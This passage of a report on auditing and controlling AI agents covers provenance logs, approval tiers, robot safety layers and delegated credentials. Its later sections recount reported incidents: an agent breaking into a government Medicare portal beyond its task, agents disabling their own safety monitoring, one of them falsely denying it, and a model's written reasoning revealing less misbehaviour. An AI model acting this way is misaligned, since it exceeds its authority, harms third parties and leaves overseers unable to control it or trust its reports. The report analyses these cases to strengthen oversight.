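A log of only software commands would contain just the last two rows, and the Analyst would appear to have made the discovery. PROV, the data model used in Allied IMPACT, could represent the whole chain, but the auditing program has to infer the links from conversation, whereas in Allied IMPACT the modules' messages supply them.

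The program found a complete chain for 392 of 1,596 ideas, about a quarter. The team rejected or postponed some of the others, and many needed no change to the code. In some cases, the program may have missed a link.

The amount of text was a poor guide to who made the decisions. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made 31% to 38% of the decisions in each session, while the Team Lead made 53% to 58%.

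### How far the labels agreed

Luthra and colleagues had a human annotator and two OpenAI models check samples of the chains. The agents and the auditing program both used Anthropic's models, so OpenAI's models were less likely to repeat their errors. A chain passed only if every link was correct, including the credit for each step.

| Checked by | Decision chains confirmed | Correction chains confirmed |
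|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 8 of 13 (62%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 390 of 450 (87%) | 330 of 392 (84%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 377 of 450 (84%) | 310 of 392 (79%) |

The two models gave the same verdict on 91% of the decision chains, but each agreed with the annotator on only seven of the 13 that the annotator also checked. The annotator rejected five of these 13 chains and each model rejected one. These counts imply that each model accepted all five chains that the annotator rejected. The same calculation for the correction chains shows that Sol accepted all three that the annotator rejected and Astra accepted two of them.

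Eight rejected chains are too few to estimate an error rate, and the annotator may have been wrong about some of them. Luthra and colleagues treat neither people nor models as the ground truth. Still, the pattern suggests that the models may overlook the same faults, in which case their agreement with each other would be weak evidence that they are right.

Two human annotators also labelled 60 messages by their main purpose, such as idea, decision or question. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

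κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The human annotators agreed on 57% of the messages, for a kappa of 0.47, conventionally called moderate. Each OpenAI model had a kappa of about 0.7 with the auditing program. The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases, so agreement on ordinary messages is probably higher. The annotators were probably not outsiders either, since their initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

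Most disagreements were between similar labels, such as idea and decision. These disagreements hardly affect a study of teamwork, but they could change the outcome of an inquiry. "We could narrow the search area" may be a suggestion or an order, depending on who wrote it and what the others expected. The simplest remedy is to have people mark their decisions as they make them.

The overall results changed little when the researchers counted only chains that both OpenAI models had confirmed. The share of decisions that drew on someone else's input fell from 42–52% to 37–46%. But the researchers caution that individual labels and links are uncertain. An inquiry is usually about one decision, so investigators should use such an audit to find the relevant messages in the transcript and then read them.

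### A chemistry agent with limited authority

The auditing program in VISION-CC identified who had decided what after the work was done. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) instead set limits on their agent beforehand. The aim was to find which of six chemical treatments produced the most of a certain dye. People prepared the samples in 28 small wells on a plate, and the agent chose which ones to measure on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its molecules.

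| Authority | Actions |
|---|---|
| Agent, at any time | Read the project's records, analyse data, write up results and prepare forms for a person to submit |
| Agent, while a researcher has "agent execution" switched on | Register a plate; submit a single measurement |
| Agent, within an approved campaign | Choose and submit wells, repeat failed measurements, record results and close the campaign |
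| Humans only | Approve the campaign's objective, method, wells, sample volume and maximum number of measurements; release the emergency stop |
| Forbidden to the agent | Exceed the approved limits, delete records or alter the history of its own commands |

These are authorised powers in Gillespie's sense. The software also checks how many measurements the agent has used. The agent drafts the campaign's limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher approves the agent's draft.

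A researcher can withdraw permission in three ways. Switching off agent execution takes effect before the agent next tries to change anything. A stop button cancels what the agent is doing. An emergency stop blocks all further submissions until a person releases it. None of these interrupts a measurement already running on the instrument.

In the main trial, the agent issued 465 commands and the software refused or postponed 12 of them. It blocked one measurement because the researcher had not yet switched on agent execution, and the agent then posted a request for the researcher to review. The software also twice stopped the agent from starting a second campaign, with its own limits, on the same experiment. The other nine cases involved duplicate requests or a busy instrument.

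The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its budget. The trial therefore shows that a useful agent can work within these limits, but it barely tests whether they would stop an agent that tried to break them. Nobody used the stop button or the emergency stop, so the trial did not test those controls.

The agent worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. It chose the same best treatment as a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software. In 23 simulated campaigns using the same data, it found the best well every time it was allowed at least eight measurements. When it was allowed enough measurements to cover the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one only on its 21st measurement. The person who sets a limit can therefore influence the agent's choices within it, which is a reason to log that person's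 name.

One change bypassed the approval procedure. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign's record. The campaign used only 20 measurements in the end, but the software would have enforced the new limit even though it had never gone through the approval step. Anyone who can edit the stored limit can change it without approval, so the log has to include such edits.

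Liu and colleagues' system attributes record changes to both the agent and the owner of the project's online room. Several researchers can share a room, so the owner may not be the person who gave the instruction.

### Approval by tier and checks on robots

The chemistry researcher approves a whole campaign once. A proposal for security teams at financial firms instead decides action by action how much approval is necessary. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, define three tiers:

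| Tier | Typical actions | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up a threat or sorting alerts | None |
| 2 | Containing a threat in a way the firm can undo; drafting a notice to a regulator | An analyst countersigns |
| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to undo, affect customers or bind the firm | A named person approves and records the reasons |

In one example, an agent examines an email that seems to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its own confidence as 0.71. These ratings send the case to Tier 2, and work stops until an analyst countersigns.

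Tiers save people's attention for actions that matter, which should reduce the rubber-stamping that comes with long queues. In this version, however, the main agent assigns the tier, based partly on confidence scores, so an overconfident agent would receive less supervision when it needed more. A fixed list of Tier 3 actions that the agent cannot change would be safer. The tiers also allow the analyst who started the work to countersign it, so they don't guarantee separation of duty.

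Fatouros and colleagues have published a plan for testing this proposal but have not yet carried it out. The planned test of tier assignment would accept an F1 score of 0.9, which could leave some severe actions in too low a tier.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot design tested only in simulation. Separate software checks each action the robot's agent proposes and can allow it, deny it, refer it to a person or modify it, for example by reducing grip force and speed when people are nearby. When the software modifies an action, the log needs to include both the requested and the modified versions. If the robot drops a glass because its grip was too weak, the person who wrote the force limit may be more responsible than the agent.

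In 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the layer and 100% without it. The layer detected 61.3% of violations during execution, but this figure mostly reflects the sensitivities the researchers assumed for the simulated detectors, which ranged from 30% to 90% and averaged 60%. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the layer would detect violations on real robots.

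Qin and colleagues also prove that no action can bypass the checks, assuming that the checking layer is the only route to the robot's motors. A real system may have another route, at least to the limits that the checks enforce, as the chemistry laboratory's budget change illustrates.

### Credentials for delegated work

Once software can hold a role, the role's name no longer shows whether a person acted. In *ANASSA*, Papantoniou and Hilton (2026) propose 47 roles for systems that analyse maps and other spatial data. An AI agent, an ordinary program or a person could fill any of them. They have evaluated the design only on paper. To use a log from such a team, investigators would need to know who or what filled each role at the time, and on whose behalf.

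A delegated credential can supply this information. Suppose Major Haddad has an assistant program that reads engagement requests and summarises them for her. A server can issue the program a signed credential that names them both and limits what the program may do, so that it doesn't have to work through her account.

The usual technical basis is OAuth, the set of standards that lets one program use another service on a person's behalf. RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, defines a field for the party acting on someone's behalf. The main contents of the assistant's credential could be:

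```
{
  "sub": "haddad",
  "act": { "sub": "request-assistant" },
  "scope": "requests:read summaries:write",
  "exp": 1773329400
}
```

The first line identifies the user and the second line identifies the agent. The scope lets the agent read requests and write summaries, but not approve anything. The last line is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, which here is 15:30 UTC on 12 March 2026. If the agent tries to approve request 118, the system can refuse and log the attempt under both names.

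If the assistant passes part of the work to another agent, a new credential can list the earlier agent inside the entry for the current one. Under the standard, only the current agent counts when a system decides whether to allow an action, but the earlier names show an inquiry how the work reached that agent. The standard allows the issuing server to make the new credential narrower than the old one but does not require it. Blycha and colleagues' Australian proposal would make this compulsory.

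*OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a draft submitted to the IETF in 2025, would add a step in which the user consents to a particular named agent. Such drafts have no official standing unless the IETF adopts them.

Fatouros and colleagues' design attaches a similar object, the Security Context, to each piece of work. It contains the organisation, the user, the user's role, the permitted tools and data, how the work started, and when the permission expires. Later steps may receive a narrower version but never a broader one. The Security Context has no field for the agent. Each finding names the agent that produced it and refers to the Security Context, so a reviewer has to combine the two.

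None of these credentials contains the instruction. Haddad's assistant may have permission to write summaries, but the credential doesn't show whether she asked for a summary of request 118 or of every request that week. A reference to the original instruction would let a reviewer compare what she asked for with what the assistant did.

### When a task is not a permission

This difference between a task and a permission was central to several incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that, at that stage,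 no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The task gave the agent a goal but did not authorise it to enter a closed system, and nobody at OpenAI could have authorised it to enter an Australian government portal. A log that recorded only "authorised to research medical spending" would make the agent's authority look broader than it was. If the agent's credential had listed the permitted sources, a monitor could at least have raised an alarm when the agent went beyond them.

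In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents later falsely denied having done so.

The chemistry laboratory avoided this kind of ambiguity by separating instructions from permissions. A researcher could discuss a measurement with the agent, but the software would not run it until the researcher turned on a switch that the agent could not operate. Monitoring needs at least as much protection, so an instruction to finish a job should never be enough to change what the monitor records.

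A log also needs to record who granted a permission and why. AAP reported two tests in which AI agents had internet access. The government evaluator AISI had allowed it in one test as part of its standard procedure, while the testing company Irregular had opened the connection by mistake in the other. An entry such as "internet access: on" would look the same in both logs, and an inquiry that relied on it could blame the agent for using a connection that its testers had intended it to have.

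### Eighty-three days before an email

Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show how long the news of the Medicare breach took to reach the people responsible for the portal:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
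| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The causes of delay differed at each stage. OpenAI found the incident through a review of billions of past agent runs, so a record had probably existed since June without anyone recognising what it contained. After documenting the incident, the company took another 29 days to tell the agency, and did so through an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Information Age notes that the agency has a security centre open around the clock, and a telephone call to it would probably have been faster. The last delay, of several days, was inside the Australian government.

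Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Part of the delay may have been reasonable, since a company needs to establish what happened before it alarms a government. But a short first warning would have let the agency repair the portal and save its records while OpenAI continued its review.

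ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and that the company was developing a framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws would not have covered these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". A useful rule would set the reporting deadline from the moment a developer first has good reason to suspect that its agent has entered someone else's system. The developer's log would then have to include that moment, and when and how the developer told the system's owner.

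### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The October denial is the clearest reason not to rely on an agent's description of its own actions. An inquiry that only asked the agent would have received a false answer, and OpenAI needed other evidence to know it was false.

An agent can also be wrong without denying anything. During the VISION-CC experiments, the scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the Team Lead confirmed that this setting was in place. The setting was correct, but a fault in the code kept the measurements on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist noticed this on the Writer's map, and the steering agent corrected the code. The fault was visible in the instrument's record of positions, but a log of the Team Lead's statements would have contained only a truthful confirmation.

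In the second VISION-CC session, the Team Lead could keep less text in its working memory, and the software shortened the Team Lead's history 21 times. The specialist agents corrected many of the Team Lead's statements about their programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the two facts may be connected. If so, an agent's account becomes less reliable over a long task, when people most need a summary.

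Some models write out their reasoning as they work, which can help investigators. But OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before, Fortune reported. Investigators should therefore treat written reasoning as a claim to be checked against the commands the agent sent and the changes other systems recorded.

Those records have to be outside the agent's control, as they were in Kekatos and colleagues' simulations. Even a hash chain cannot reveal actions the agent took while the recorder was off. The recorder should therefore log each time someone or something turns it off, and send that entry to a system the agent cannot reach.

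The affected organisation's own log can be independent evidence, but it may not identify who acted. Scientific American reported that after an attack in July, the AI company Hugging Face had evidence of many thousands of actions by an autonomous agent but did not know which language model was behind them. OpenAI later investigated and found that its own agent was responsible. Delegated credentials would not have identified the agent, because an intruder has no reason to present them. Investigators had to connect the victim's record of what happened with the developer's record of which agent had been running.

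Even complete records are useful only if someone finds the right entries. ITPro wrote that Anthropic had an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts for incidents like OpenAI's and initially reported three. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company identified that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Comparing a list of the test runs that had internet access with a list of the runs searched might have revealed the gap without any AI.
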